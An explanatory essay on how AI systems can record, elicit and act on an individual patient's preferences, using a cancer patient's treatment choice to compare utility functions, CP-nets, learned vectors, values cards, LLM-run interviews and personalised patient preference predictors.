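Harmless-looking entries can also contradict each other. Suppose she doesn't mind whether her appointments are in the morning or the evening, but would take the bus in the morning and a taxi in the evening. "Doesn't mind" means that, all else equal, a morning bus is as good as an evening bus, and a morning taxi is as good as an evening taxi. But she prefers the bus to a taxi in the morning and a taxi to the bus in the evening, which together imply that a morning bus is better than an evening bus. A system would have to detect the contradiction and ask her what she meant.

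The system can find the best conceivable outcome in time proportional to the number of features, by working from parents to children and picking the top value for each feature. But a hospital usually has to compare two particular treatments, and *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that this comparison can be NP-hard even in networks without loops. This means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as the network grows. The difficulty doesn't matter for Ruth's handful of features, but it could for a record with hundreds.

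Boutilier and colleagues illustrate one use of CP-nets with a medical record containing scans and notes. A doctor's CP-net sets how the record appears on screen. The viewer's clicks add constraints, and the system chooses the display the doctor would most prefer among those that meet the constraints. The network is readable, but it records the preferences of the doctor, who supplies the content, rather than those of the viewer.

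### Hard limits and priority orders

Sometimes a person won't give up one thing for any amount of another. Ruth could set a hard limit, such as being alive at month 20, and ask for the most comfortable treatment that meets it. The system picks A because B doesn't meet the limit, and Ruth can understand that reason without a formula.

This works neatly because the example treats survival as certain. If A gave Ruth an 80 per cent chance of reaching the wedding and B gave her none, a required minimum of 75 per cent would select A, but a minimum of 90 per cent would leave the system with no treatment to recommend. Ruth would have to choose the minimum, and she may have no strong view on whether it should be 75 or 90 per cent.

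Ruth could also rank her aims. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes this kind of ranking as treating some kinds of value as infinitely more important than others. If she ranks comfort first, the system chooses B, and if she ranks length of life first, it chooses A. Either ranking is easy to read and compute, but with comfort first, the system would sacrifice ten years of life for slightly less nausea. Few people mean that when they call comfort their priority. Soft constraints are less strict because they score how well an option meets each requirement, but Ruth would then have to judge numbers again.

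### Learned vectors

Recommendation systems often store a user as a vector, a list of numbers fitted to past behaviour, and store another vector for each item. To score an item, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose Ruth's vector is (0.2, −1.1, 0.7), item A's is (0.9, 0.4, 0.3) and item B's is (0.1, −0.5, 0.6). A scores 0.18 − 0.44 + 0.21 = −0.05 and B scores 0.02 + 0.55 + 0.42 = 0.99, so the system recommends B.

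Ruth can't tell whether her −1.1 reflects a dislike of nausea, a long drive to the hospital or something else. The number may not have a meaning of its own. If the engineers reversed the sign of the second number in all three vectors, Ruth's would become 1.1 and every score would stay the same. Only the scores affect what the system does, and many different sets of vectors produce the same scores.

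Ruth's vector has no entry for the wedding that she could correct, so she can change the vector only by behaving differently and waiting for the system to learn from that. This may be acceptable for films, but most patients face a choice like hers only once, so her vector would mainly reflect what people like her have chosen. Training a model to act on such vectors is a separate problem, covered later.

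### Plain-language profiles

Ruth could write, "I hate feeling ill and would give up some time to avoid it, but I want to be at my daughter's wedding in twenty months." This covers more than her utility function did, and she can correct it by editing a sentence. But a system can't calculate with it, so a language model has to infer how much time she would give up and whether she would still want to attend if she were too sick to enjoy the day.

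In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call this format "values-as-text" and doubt that it can guide a system reliably. In their example, a student asks a model instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers would do some of both. The instruction doesn't specify which kind of help to give, so the model relies on patterns in its training data. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong might make the model refuse to give any medical advice, and nobody could reliably predict that from the wording.

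This objection applies less to Ruth's profile than to a general principle, because the profile concerns one decision and names a specific event. But if she builds the profile by chatting with a model, neither she nor an auditor can easily tell what she would have volunteered from what she accepted at the model's suggestion. A company that wants to sell treatment A could get a sentence favouring it into Ruth's profile without overriding her.

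### Recording why

Edelman and colleagues want records of preferences to include reasons. A preference ranking can show that someone puts health first, but not that she does so to be there for her children. They propose a "thick model of value", a structured representation that specifies what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, while leaving people free to choose their own values.

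*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes the most concrete version, "values cards". Each card lists what a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to her, which a language model draws out in an interview. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, people decide how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up attending to whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience. A "moral graph" then records which of two cards someone judges wiser in a given context. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said the process gave them a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

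In Ruth's case, the context would be choosing treatment with limited time left. One card might be about avoiding suffering, and another about being present, and well enough to take part, when her family needs her. If she judges the second card wiser here, the record shows why the wedding matters and also covers events she never listed. If a grandchild were due in month 22, a system could infer that the birth matters too, whereas her additive function would give it no weight until somebody added an attribute for it.

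The format has two weaknesses for a patient. First, Edelman and colleagues want it to separate values from tastes and passing wants, but Ruth's dislike of nausea is arguably a taste, and her choice depends on it. A filter strict enough to keep out impulse purchases might also keep out much of what her doctor needs to know. Second, a card doesn't specify how many months of life the value on it is worth to her. Turning the cards into a choice between A and B therefore takes another step, which the moral-graph method doesn't include. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

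Their larger aim, which they call full-stack alignment, is to align both AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. They argue that companies lose information about people at each level. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender, then "daily active users" for the company and quarterly revenue in the market. A structured record could in principle preserve the original wish through these levels. One of their proposals is an AI intermediary that would bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay an AI company according to how much it benefited them by their own values. This would change the company's data and also its incentive, which a better file format alone can't change. The proposal depends on a measure of benefit that the company can't game, which they list as an open research question.

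### Comparing the formats

| Format | What it can express | Can Ruth read it? | Can Ruth correct it? | Can a system compute a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive utility function | Trade-offs and risk, if the attributes are independent | Yes, with the weights converted into months | Yes, though changing one weight shifts the others | Yes |
| CP-net | Rankings that depend on circumstances | Yes | Yes, if the edit creates no contradiction | Not between A and B, unless Ruth ranks them herself |
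| Hard limits and priority orders | Refusals to trade | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless no option meets the limits |
| Learned vector | Patterns in past behaviour | No | Only by behaving differently | Yes |
| Plain-language profile | Almost anything | Yes | Yes | Only through a language model's interpretation |
| Structured account of values | Reasons, and which value matters more in a context | Yes | Yes | Not without a further step |

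Suppose Ruth's daughter postpones the wedding to month 26, and neither treatment would keep Ruth alive that long. Ruth can update her plain-language profile in seconds, but she can't predict what the model will recommend. It ought to recommend B, because the wedding no longer favours either treatment and Ruth dislikes feeling ill, but it might recommend A for coming closer to the date. In the additive function, someone has to change A's wedding score to 0. That takes more expertise than updating the profile, but anyone can check the new totals, 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B, which favour B. The hard limit, now "alive at month 26", rules out both treatments. The new date can't be entered in the learned vector.

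A sensible compromise would keep both the text and the numbers. A language model could draft weights from Ruth's profile and show them to her in months of life ("you would give up 12 months of life to avoid heavy side effects"). The system would use the weights only after she agreed to them. The text and the weights could later become inconsistent, so the designers would need a rule for which one takes precedence.

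### When a person can't rank the options

All these records require Ruth to have a ranking. Suppose that, leaving the wedding aside, she thinks for a long time and prefers neither A nor B. They might be equally good to her, which philosophers check with the small-improvement test. Ruth is offered A+, which is treatment A with one extra week of life, and she prefers it to A. If A and B were equally good to her, she would also prefer A+ to B, so if she still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B are not equally good to her.

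No single utility function can represent Ruth's preferences, because it gives each treatment one number. If u(A) and u(B) differ, the function ranks one treatment above the other, which Ruth declined to do. If they are equal, then u(A+) is greater than u(B) because it is greater than u(A), so the function ranks A+ above B, which she also declined to do. A system that maximises the function will act on a ranking that the function required but Ruth didn't make, and it will do so for every patient in her position.

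Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* reports that the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the underlying mistake the "trichotomy assumption", the belief that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", or comparable and roughly as valuable overall, but good in different ways. She thinks tossing a coin is permissible between incomparable options, which can't be compared at all, but never, on the merits of the options alone, between options on a par. Wang uses one term, incommensurable, for any pair that is neither ranked nor equal, and sees nothing wrong with choosing arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, though both Wang and Chang would object to a coin toss for Ruth.

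A minority of philosophers think that hard choices are hard only because people lack information. On that view, one treatment is better for Ruth and she hasn't found out which. Wang argues instead that a choice can stay hard even when a person knows exactly what each option would lead to. A system can't settle the dispute, but it can describe the side effects to Ruth in more detail and ask again. If she then forms a preference, the problem was at least partly a lack of information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

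One reply is to store a set of utility functions. Ruth's weights valued light side effects at twelve months of life. If she can't settle on a figure, her record could include every function that values them at between eight and twelve months, and the system would recommend a treatment only if every function ranked it first. A offers nine extra months, so some functions favor it and others don't. An extra week doesn't change that, just as in the small-improvement test. If the wedding then counts for another six months, A's advantage is worth fifteen and every function ranks A first. However, a wide range often yields no recommendation, while a narrow one brings back the forced ranking. The range also doesn't show whether Ruth is torn or has answered too few questions.

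A system can also keep the scores separate, as a vector with named entries. A is then (24 months, 0.5) and B is (15 months, 0.9). The system discards any option if another is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. The remaining options form the Pareto set. Wang describes a study of liver allocation by Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of policies, compared them on deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, and left policymakers to choose from the Pareto set. The method is useful for removing bad options, but it can't identify a hard choice. A treatment offering one day of life with light side effects would stay in the set alongside A, although Ruth would reject it instantly. Two treatments that she considered exactly equal could also both stay in the set.

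Chang proposes that machines recognise hard choices and hand them to people. In an interview reported in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she concedes that this will be expensive. The approach suits Ruth, who has one momentous decision and time to discuss it with her doctor. It doesn't suit a self-driving car, which picks a new path at every time step, or a news feed, which would have to interrupt its reader for every post. Wang argues that keeping a human involved is inadequate in many such settings, and that a system built only to optimise can't recognise which choices to hand over. Language models are a partial exception because they can describe a choice as hard, but they may do so without having found anything about Ruth's preferences that makes it hard.

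Deferring to Ruth also means recording when she decided and letting that later entry replace the earlier ones. Chang thinks people settle hard choices by committing to one option, and that the commitment itself gives them new reasons for it. If Ruth commits to B and a gentler last year at home, she will have a preference she didn't have the week before. A system that averaged it with her earlier answers would treat her decision as noise.

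## Eliciting and inferring preferences

Ruth's rating of 0.5 for life with heavy side effects decides her treatment, so a system needs a reliable way to elicit it. It could ask her to mark a point on a line from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). This takes seconds, but it doesn't require her to give anything up. She might choose 0.5 because heavy side effects sound about half as bad as dying, without considering whether she would give up even a month of life to avoid them. Yu and colleagues add that rating scales work poorly under uncertainty, which most medical decisions involve. Decision analysts therefore often use questions in which the patient must give something up.

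### Gambles, trade-offs and repeated choices

In the standard gamble, Ruth imagines risking her life. She compares 24 months with heavy side effects, for certain, with a treatment that gives her 24 months in full health with probability *p* and kills her at once with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer changes *p* until she has no preference. The two options then have the same expected utility:

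u(heavy) = (*p* × 1) + ((1 − *p*) × 0) = *p*

If she settles at *p* = 0.5, her utility is 0.5. She would accept an even chance of dying today to escape the side effects, a choice that is hard for anyone to imagine.

The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. Ruth compares 24 months with heavy side effects with *x* months in full health. She would take 20 healthy months and refuse 6, and the interviewer closes in on the number at which she has no preference. For Ruth it is 12:

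24 × u(heavy) = 12 × 1, so u(heavy) = 12/24 = 0.5

Colin holds out for 19.2 healthy months, which gives his rating of 0.8.

The same patient can get different numbers from the two methods, even if she answers both perfectly. The time trade-off formula assumes that every month counts equally. Suppose Ruth values the first months most, so that *t* months in a state are worth u × √*t* to her. She still swaps 24 months with heavy side effects for 12 healthy ones, so u × √24 = √12, and her u is about 0.71. The standard gamble would give 0.71, because both of its options last 24 months and the √24 cancels, but the time trade-off would still give 0.5. Light side effects, which she rates at 0.9 by the time trade-off, would be about 0.95 in the gamble.

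Confusing the two sets of numbers could lead a system to recommend the wrong treatment for Ruth. If it multiplied her standard-gamble ratings by months, it would score A at about 17.0 and B at about 14.2, and would recommend A. But A is worth 12 healthy months to her, while B is worth 13.5. Her record should therefore store the question she answered along with the number.

A discrete choice experiment doesn't look for a point of indifference. The analyst shows the patient a series of paired treatments and asks which she would pick each time. The analyst then looks for weights (β) that make her choices as likely as possible. If a treatment's value V is the sum of its attributes times their weights, a common formula for the chance that she picks A over B is

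P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

If A and B have equal value, the chance of choosing A is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as A's value rises further above B's. Suppose the weights inferred from Ruth's choices are 0.2 for each month of life and −2.4 for having heavy side effects rather than light ones. A offers nine more months than B but has heavy side effects where B has light ones, so V_A − V_B = (0.2 × 9) − 2.4 = −0.6, and she would pick A about 35 per cent of the time. Dividing 2.4 by 0.2 shows that avoiding heavy side effects is worth twelve months of life to her, the same as under her earlier weights.

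Each question is easier to answer than a gamble that risks death, but a dozen answers from one patient give only a rough estimate of her weights, so analysts usually pool answers from many patients. They also need a separate question about death or survival time to place the weights on the scale from 0 to 1.

### Averages from population surveys

Interviewing every patient takes a long time, so health systems often use utilities from surveys instead. The best-known instrument is the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on which patients describe their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels for each, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. Researchers ask a sample of the public to value some of these states, often by time trade-off, and fit a formula to estimate the values of the rest. The value assigned to a patient's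 health is therefore based on other people's preferences, even though the patient describes it.

Using the earlier average of 0.65 led to the wrong treatment for Ruth, and a larger survey would not have helped her. Suppose patients' ratings of the heavy state are spread evenly from 0.3 to 1. Their average is 0.65, so the system recommends treatment A to everyone. But treatment B is better for the 37.5 per cent of patients whose ratings are below the break-even point of 0.5625. Surveying ten times as many people would make the average more precise, but the system would still recommend the wrong treatment to those patients.

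Average preferences suit decisions that an institution makes once for many people, such as whether to offer a screening programme. Yu and colleagues see a threat to individual autonomy when a clinic applies them to one person. The EQ-5D questionnaire also doesn't ask about personal events such as weddings.

### Choosing the next question

Adaptive questioning reduces the burden on the patient by choosing each question in the light of the answers so far. A system could aim to learn her rating as precisely as possible, but it only needs to know enough to choose her treatment. The value of a question is then the expected score of the best treatment after she answers it, minus the expected score of the best treatment now:

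Value = Σ P(answer) × (best expected score given the answer) − (best expected score now)

Suppose the same patients have ratings spread evenly from 0.3 to 1. If the system asks nothing, it recommends A. It can ask whether a patient would swap 24 months with heavy side effects for a certain number of healthy months, but it must choose that number.

| Healthy months offered | Rating tested | Patients who accept | Recommendation if they accept | Average gain, in healthy months |
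|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 0.5625 | 37.5% | B | 1.18 |
| 15.6 | 0.65 | 50% | B | 1.05 |
| 21.6 | 0.9 | 86% | A | 0 |

The question about 15.6 months splits the patients in half, so it narrows down the rating fastest. But the question about 13.5 months is more useful, because it divides patients at the point where the best treatment changes. Asking about 21.6 months doesn't help, because the system recommends treatment A whatever the patient answers.

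This efficiency limits what the system learns. If Ruth accepts 13.5 months, her answer shows only that her rating is below 0.5625, and the system would have to question her again if her doctor offered a treatment C. A patient whose true rating is close to the threshold is also most likely to answer the decisive question wrongly. The system could ask that question twice, in different words, with little extra effort.

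### Interviews run by language models

A list of prepared questions would have revealed the wedding only if its designer had thought of family events. A language model can ask Ruth what she is looking forward to and follow up on her answer.

The largest test so far measured general attitudes rather than treatment choices. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, describe how researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind simulated 1,052 people, using two-hour spoken interviews conducted by an AI model. The interviews covered subjects such as childhood, career and views on immigration. The simulations then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They predicted people's answers about 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

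That 85 per cent is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers, but readers can easily mistake it for accuracy alone. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, a score of 85 per cent would mean that the simulation got 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 per cent of the answers right. Earp and colleagues explain the ratio correctly, then suggest that 85 per cent accuracy in medicine would far exceed what most relatives achieve. They are right about relatives, but the interview study doesn't show that anyone is close to that accuracy in medicine. A medical version would need its own interview and test.

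### Stating preferences and showing them

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people communicate their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. It introduces the experiment with the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. She may get a ticket with a dreadful layover because she didn't think to rule one out.

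Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online between February and April 2026 and analysed the results of 267. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Participants had to spend at least a minute on the prompt and could look back at their choices. They then chose between 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the agents. The agents' decisions could determine a participant's bonus, which gave everyone a reason to write a good prompt. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their prompts, in case the words weren't their own.

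An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74 per cent of a person's new choices when given their first 13, 71 per cent when given only the prompt, and 65 per cent when given no information about the person. The difference between the first two results is statistically clear, but it amounts to less than half a question in 13. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to each person's choices, reached 75 per cent, so Claude seems to have learned about as much from the choices as conventional statistics could.

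The agent matched the prompt with only two choices when both questions were "hard" or both were designed to catch departures from expected utility. With two "easy" questions, in which one lottery was much better than the other, it reached only 68 per cent. The researchers spread the questions across participants without adapting them to anyone's answers, so this doesn't test adaptive questioning directly. It does support the idea behind it, since a question that nearly everyone answers the same way reveals little about any one person.

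Ellis and Huang also had Claude write a prompt for each person from that person's 13 choices. An agent using these prompts scored 73 per cent, not meaningfully different from 74. Text can therefore carry almost all the useful information in the choices. People's own prompts averaged 239 characters and tended to use words like "highest" and "chance", while Claude's averaged 1,546 and used words like "expected" and "value". GPT-5.4 wrote worse prompts, which scored only 71 per cent, but it reached 74 per cent with Claude's.

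Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. That is probably right, but Claude's prompts summarised choices people had already made, so they don't show that a person could have written anything similar without choosing first. The supporting evidence is also weak. The two agents' scores were closer for people whose prompts resembled Claude's, but similarity explained only about 1 per cent of the variation. A practical system could still use the result by offering Ruth a few choices, drafting a description of her preferences from her answers and letting her correct it.

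Results differed widely between people. The choice agent did better for 46 per cent of participants and the prompt agent for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. The choice agent's advantage was largest among people whose decisions departed most from expected utility. For example, many people prefer a sure prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so expected utility requires the same preference in both. Each reversal of this general kind lowered the prompt agent's score by 4.1 points and the choice agent's by 2.6. Someone who especially likes certainty may consistently show it in her choices without thinking to write it in a prompt.

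People were poor judges of which agent served them better. When one agent was more accurate, only 56 per cent picked it, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing. Letting Ruth choose how to convey her preferences gives her more control over the record, but it may not make the record more accurate.

When an agent had both kinds of information and they conflicted, Claude followed the written prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Unless the designers set a rule for such conflicts, the result depends on which model the hospital has bought.

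Lotteries for a few dollars are very different from cancer treatment, and few patients have made 13 comparable decisions, so hypothetical choices are the obvious substitute. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 discrete choice answers from 50 synthetic patients, whom they generated from the responses of real people with a history of cancer. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long term, health limitations and cost to the patient. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5 per cent of another 20. Its accuracy was 64 per cent with ten answers and 53 per cent, barely better than a coin toss, with five.

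GPT-4 may have learned mostly what the average patient wants. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* describes accuracy of about 70 per cent as coming from data in which patients' preferences were much alike, and treats individual differences as an open question. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), on moral choices about who should receive a transplant, showing language models 20 of a person's decisions did little or nothing to improve their predictions of the rest. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82 per cent accuracy, so the examples contained information about the person's priorities that the language models failed to pick up from the prompt. A hospital may do better to fit a simple statistical model to a patient's choices and use a language model only to explain the result.

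### When the wording changes the answer

In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 90 of every 100 patients live through surgery, and others read that 10 of every 100 die during or soon after it. Nobody dies during radiation, but fewer patients are alive five years later than after surgery. The share who chose radiation rose from 18 per cent when the figures described survival to 44 per cent when they described deaths, and the wording affected doctors too, despite their medical training.

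The two descriptions are equally true, so neither group gave the wrong answer. Some of those people may have had no preference between the treatments until the question prompted one. Psychologists call such preferences "constructed". Ruth's preference is likely constructed, because she has probably never traded months of life for comfort before. An interviewer who starts by offering her 20 healthy months may get a different figure from one who starts at 2.

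Interviewers can check for this by asking the question twice, once with falling offers and once with rising ones. Suppose Ruth settles at 13 healthy months when the offers fall and at 11 when they rise. Her rating is then between 0.46 and 0.54. Both figures are below 0.5625, so the system recommends B despite the inconsistency. If she settled at 15 and 11, the recommendation would depend on where the interviewer started, and it would be accurate to record that she hasn't decided. Doctors can likewise give the figures for survival and deaths together, or show her what her answers imply and let her change them.

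These checks reveal when a preference is unsettled, but settling it takes time and conversation, during which the interviewer can influence the patient. A system that gives advice while asking about preferences can therefore create the preference it records. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of emergency patients with advanced cancer in which a language model's advice influenced their preferences at least about as much as a clinician's.

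Answers can also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. A change in Ruth's health is a good reason to ask her again.

### Patients who cannot answer

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when doctors need them to. Doctors first look for wishes the patient expressed earlier, ideally in an advance directive, a document setting out the care a person would want. If there are none, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to decide as the patient would have, which is known as substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough to attempt that, the decision is based on what would benefit the patient most.

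*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

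Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would want. Researchers test them by asking people what treatment they would want in an imagined illness and asking a relative to predict the answer. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), citing a 2006 review, gives accuracy as rarely above 68 per cent, even for close family. Earp and colleagues cite the same review to say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically better, which is when the patient's values matter most. These accuracy figures also need to be compared with a baseline, because if 70 per cent of people want a treatment, a stranger who predicts yes for everyone will be right 70 per cent of the time.

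### Predicting from similar people

A patient preference predictor would estimate what S wants from the answers of people like her. Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the idea in detail in 2014. They proposed a large survey of people's age, sex, religion and other characteristics, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. An algorithm would find patterns in the answers and apply them to patients who can't speak. If most young women with S's background would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the algorithm would predict that she would too.

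Rid and Wendler considered three levels of authority for the prediction. It could inform the family's discussion, it could settle the matter unless a relative objected, or it could stand unless someone had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. Under the third option, a prediction based on averages would carry considerable weight even for a patient with unusual preferences, who is the most likely to need a relative to object.

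Critics replied that accuracy isn't enough. The strongest version of their view is that a decision made for S should rest only on reasons she would have considered, and the fact that other women of 26 refuse tube feeding is unlikely to be one of them. Mainz adds that people may care how others work out their wishes. Some might object to an algorithm that infers their choices from their religion, even if it is right.

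### A predictor trained on the patient

Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, to meet these objections. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material by or about one patient. This might include her emails, posts, medical records, recorded conversations with doctors, and answers to questionnaires and discrete choice tasks, with relatives' accounts to fill gaps. Developers could give medical material more weight by training the model on it more times. Doctors could then ask the resulting "digital psychological twin" about S's treatment, how much say she would want her family to have, and how sure she would be. It might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want to continue.

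The proposal has drawn many published responses, and one of the main worries is whether online posts are authentic. People often post a flattering version of their lives, and someone who jokes online about "pulling the plug" hasn't refused life support. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues point out that social pressure also affects what people say in a doctor's office. They cite research in which people who felt more able to express their true selves online posted more often and more personally, so a developer might be able to tell which accounts to trust. That inference is optimistic, because even frequent, emotional and sincere posts might not show whether someone would want a ventilator.

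Their better answer is that a P4 needn't use social media. Medical records seem safer, but *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched the patients' expressed wishes only 30.2 per cent of the time. A model trained on those orders would learn the hospital's plans and report them as the patient's preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* warns that records also tend to under-report the preferences of marginalised patients.

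Consent is simplest when a patient agrees in advance and chooses the sources. S never had that opportunity. The 2024 proposal lists four options for such patients: asking the family, using only public material, going ahead without consent, or not building the model. It doesn't choose among them and recommends only that hospitals follow existing law and ethics at first. The 2026 reply is stricter and calls for explicit consent, from the patient or a proxy, for each type of data. It also notes that a hospital could run an open model on its own computers, so S's emails would never have to reach an AI company. This would protect her privacy from outsiders, but her husband and doctors might still learn things she had chosen not to tell them.

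Another objection is that software can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a daughter knows from a recent conversation that her father would refuse a ventilator, doctors will respect that even if she doesn't know why. But the daughter is relying on what her father told her, and a P4's prediction may not be based on any such conversation.

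In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) uses this difference to argue against P4s. If S's messages show what she wanted, her family would do better to read them, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general public and express them in S's voice. Her relatives couldn't tell which case applied. Marchegiani instead proposes a "patient preference retriever", which would search S's files for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

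Earp and colleagues come close to this in their reply. To show that a P4 could give reasons, they imagine it citing an email in which a man said he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. A search could find that email without imitating the man who wrote it. But the dilemma leaves out pieces of evidence that are weak individually but informative together. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, none of the 13 lottery choices was an explicit statement of anyone's attitude to risk, yet together they improved the predictions. If S had a long history of declining tests, leaving hospital early and refusing help, her family might miss the pattern in a stack of extracts, and it is unknown whether fine-tuning would find it.

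### What tests have shown

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working predictor trained by machine learning. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the P4, worked with colleagues to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably hold, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners. The highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent, measured on people whose answers had not been used in training.

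The comparison with partners is the most useful part because both predicted answers from people in the same sample. The 70.6 per cent is harder to interpret without knowing how often guessing "yes" for everyone would be correct. The study also covered only one yes-or-no question, which people answered outside an emergency. It didn't test a language model fine-tuned on anyone's emails. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had yet to complete and formally test a detailed prototype of the P4.

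Researchers who run further tests will have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Suppose a patient who wants to live has always refused drips because she is terrified of needles. A model that predicts her choices would refuse a drip on her behalf, while one that follows her deeper values would accept it. Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should accept it. The usual test compares predictions with what people say they would choose, so it would count accepting the drip as an error.

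The P4's proponents have also changed their view of how accurate it must be. In 2024 they thought it would be useful if it was "somewhat more accurate" than relatives. Critics answered that it would have to be more accurate than that to justify its costs, especially if doctors use it to overrule a family. In their 2026 reply, the proponents concede that the case for a P4 would be strongest if it were significantly more accurate than relatives, but they argue that one no more accurate than a relative would still help patients who have nobody to speak for them.

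Funer and Hempeler would rather see the effort go into helping people write down their wishes in time. They argue that an advance directive is a decision, with a moral weight that no prediction can have, however accurate. Earp and colleagues accept that a clear directive takes priority, but they point out that decades of campaigning have persuaded too few people to write one, and they cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead changed people's end-of-life care.

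One suggestion from the debate that might satisfy both sides is to have a P4 draft a person's advance directive while she is still well, for her to correct and sign. Ruth could do this now, and by signing it she would make the model's prediction her own decision. She would have to read the draft sceptically, and the interviewer could reword the most important questions to see whether her answers stayed the same.

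## Making a system optimise one person's preferences

Suppose Ruth has signed her record and her hospital wants its software to act on it. The engineers could train her priorities into a model, or train the model only to predict what will happen and then apply her priorities to its predictions. The difference is easiest to see in a tool that predicts a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has cancer.

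### Predicting first and applying preferences afterwards

Let *p* be the predicted risk of cancer, *h* the harm of a needless biopsy and *b* the benefit of a needed one. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected gain from a biopsy is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

The patient should have the biopsy if this is above zero, which means *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*. Moving the *p* terms to one side gives *p*(*h* + *b*) > *h*, so the rule is to act when

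*p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*)

This gives a threshold of 10 per cent when *b* is nine times *h* and 20 per cent when it is four times *h*, as for the two patients in the earlier biopsy example. At a predicted risk of 15 per cent, the patient with the lower threshold should have the biopsy and the other should not. In units of *h*, the biopsy would give the patient with the lower threshold a gain of (0.15 × 9) − 0.85 = 0.5 and the other a loss of 0.25. Only the ratio of *b* to *h* matters, so neither patient has to assign a number to the harm of a biopsy by itself.

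The engineers could instead build the ratio into the model's training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes the common way to do this, which is to penalise some prediction errors more heavily than others. If a missed cancer has weight w₁ and a false alarm has weight w₀, the best score for the model to report when the true risk is *q* is

s = w₁*q* / (w₁*q* + w₀(1 − *q*))

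and the tool recommends a biopsy when s is at least 0.5. At a risk of 15 per cent, weights of 9 and 1 give a score of 0.61, and weights of 4 and 1 give 0.41. The recommendations match the earlier ones, but each patient now needs a separately trained model. The scores are also no longer probabilities, and a doctor who read 0.61 as a 61 per cent chance of cancer would be badly misled.

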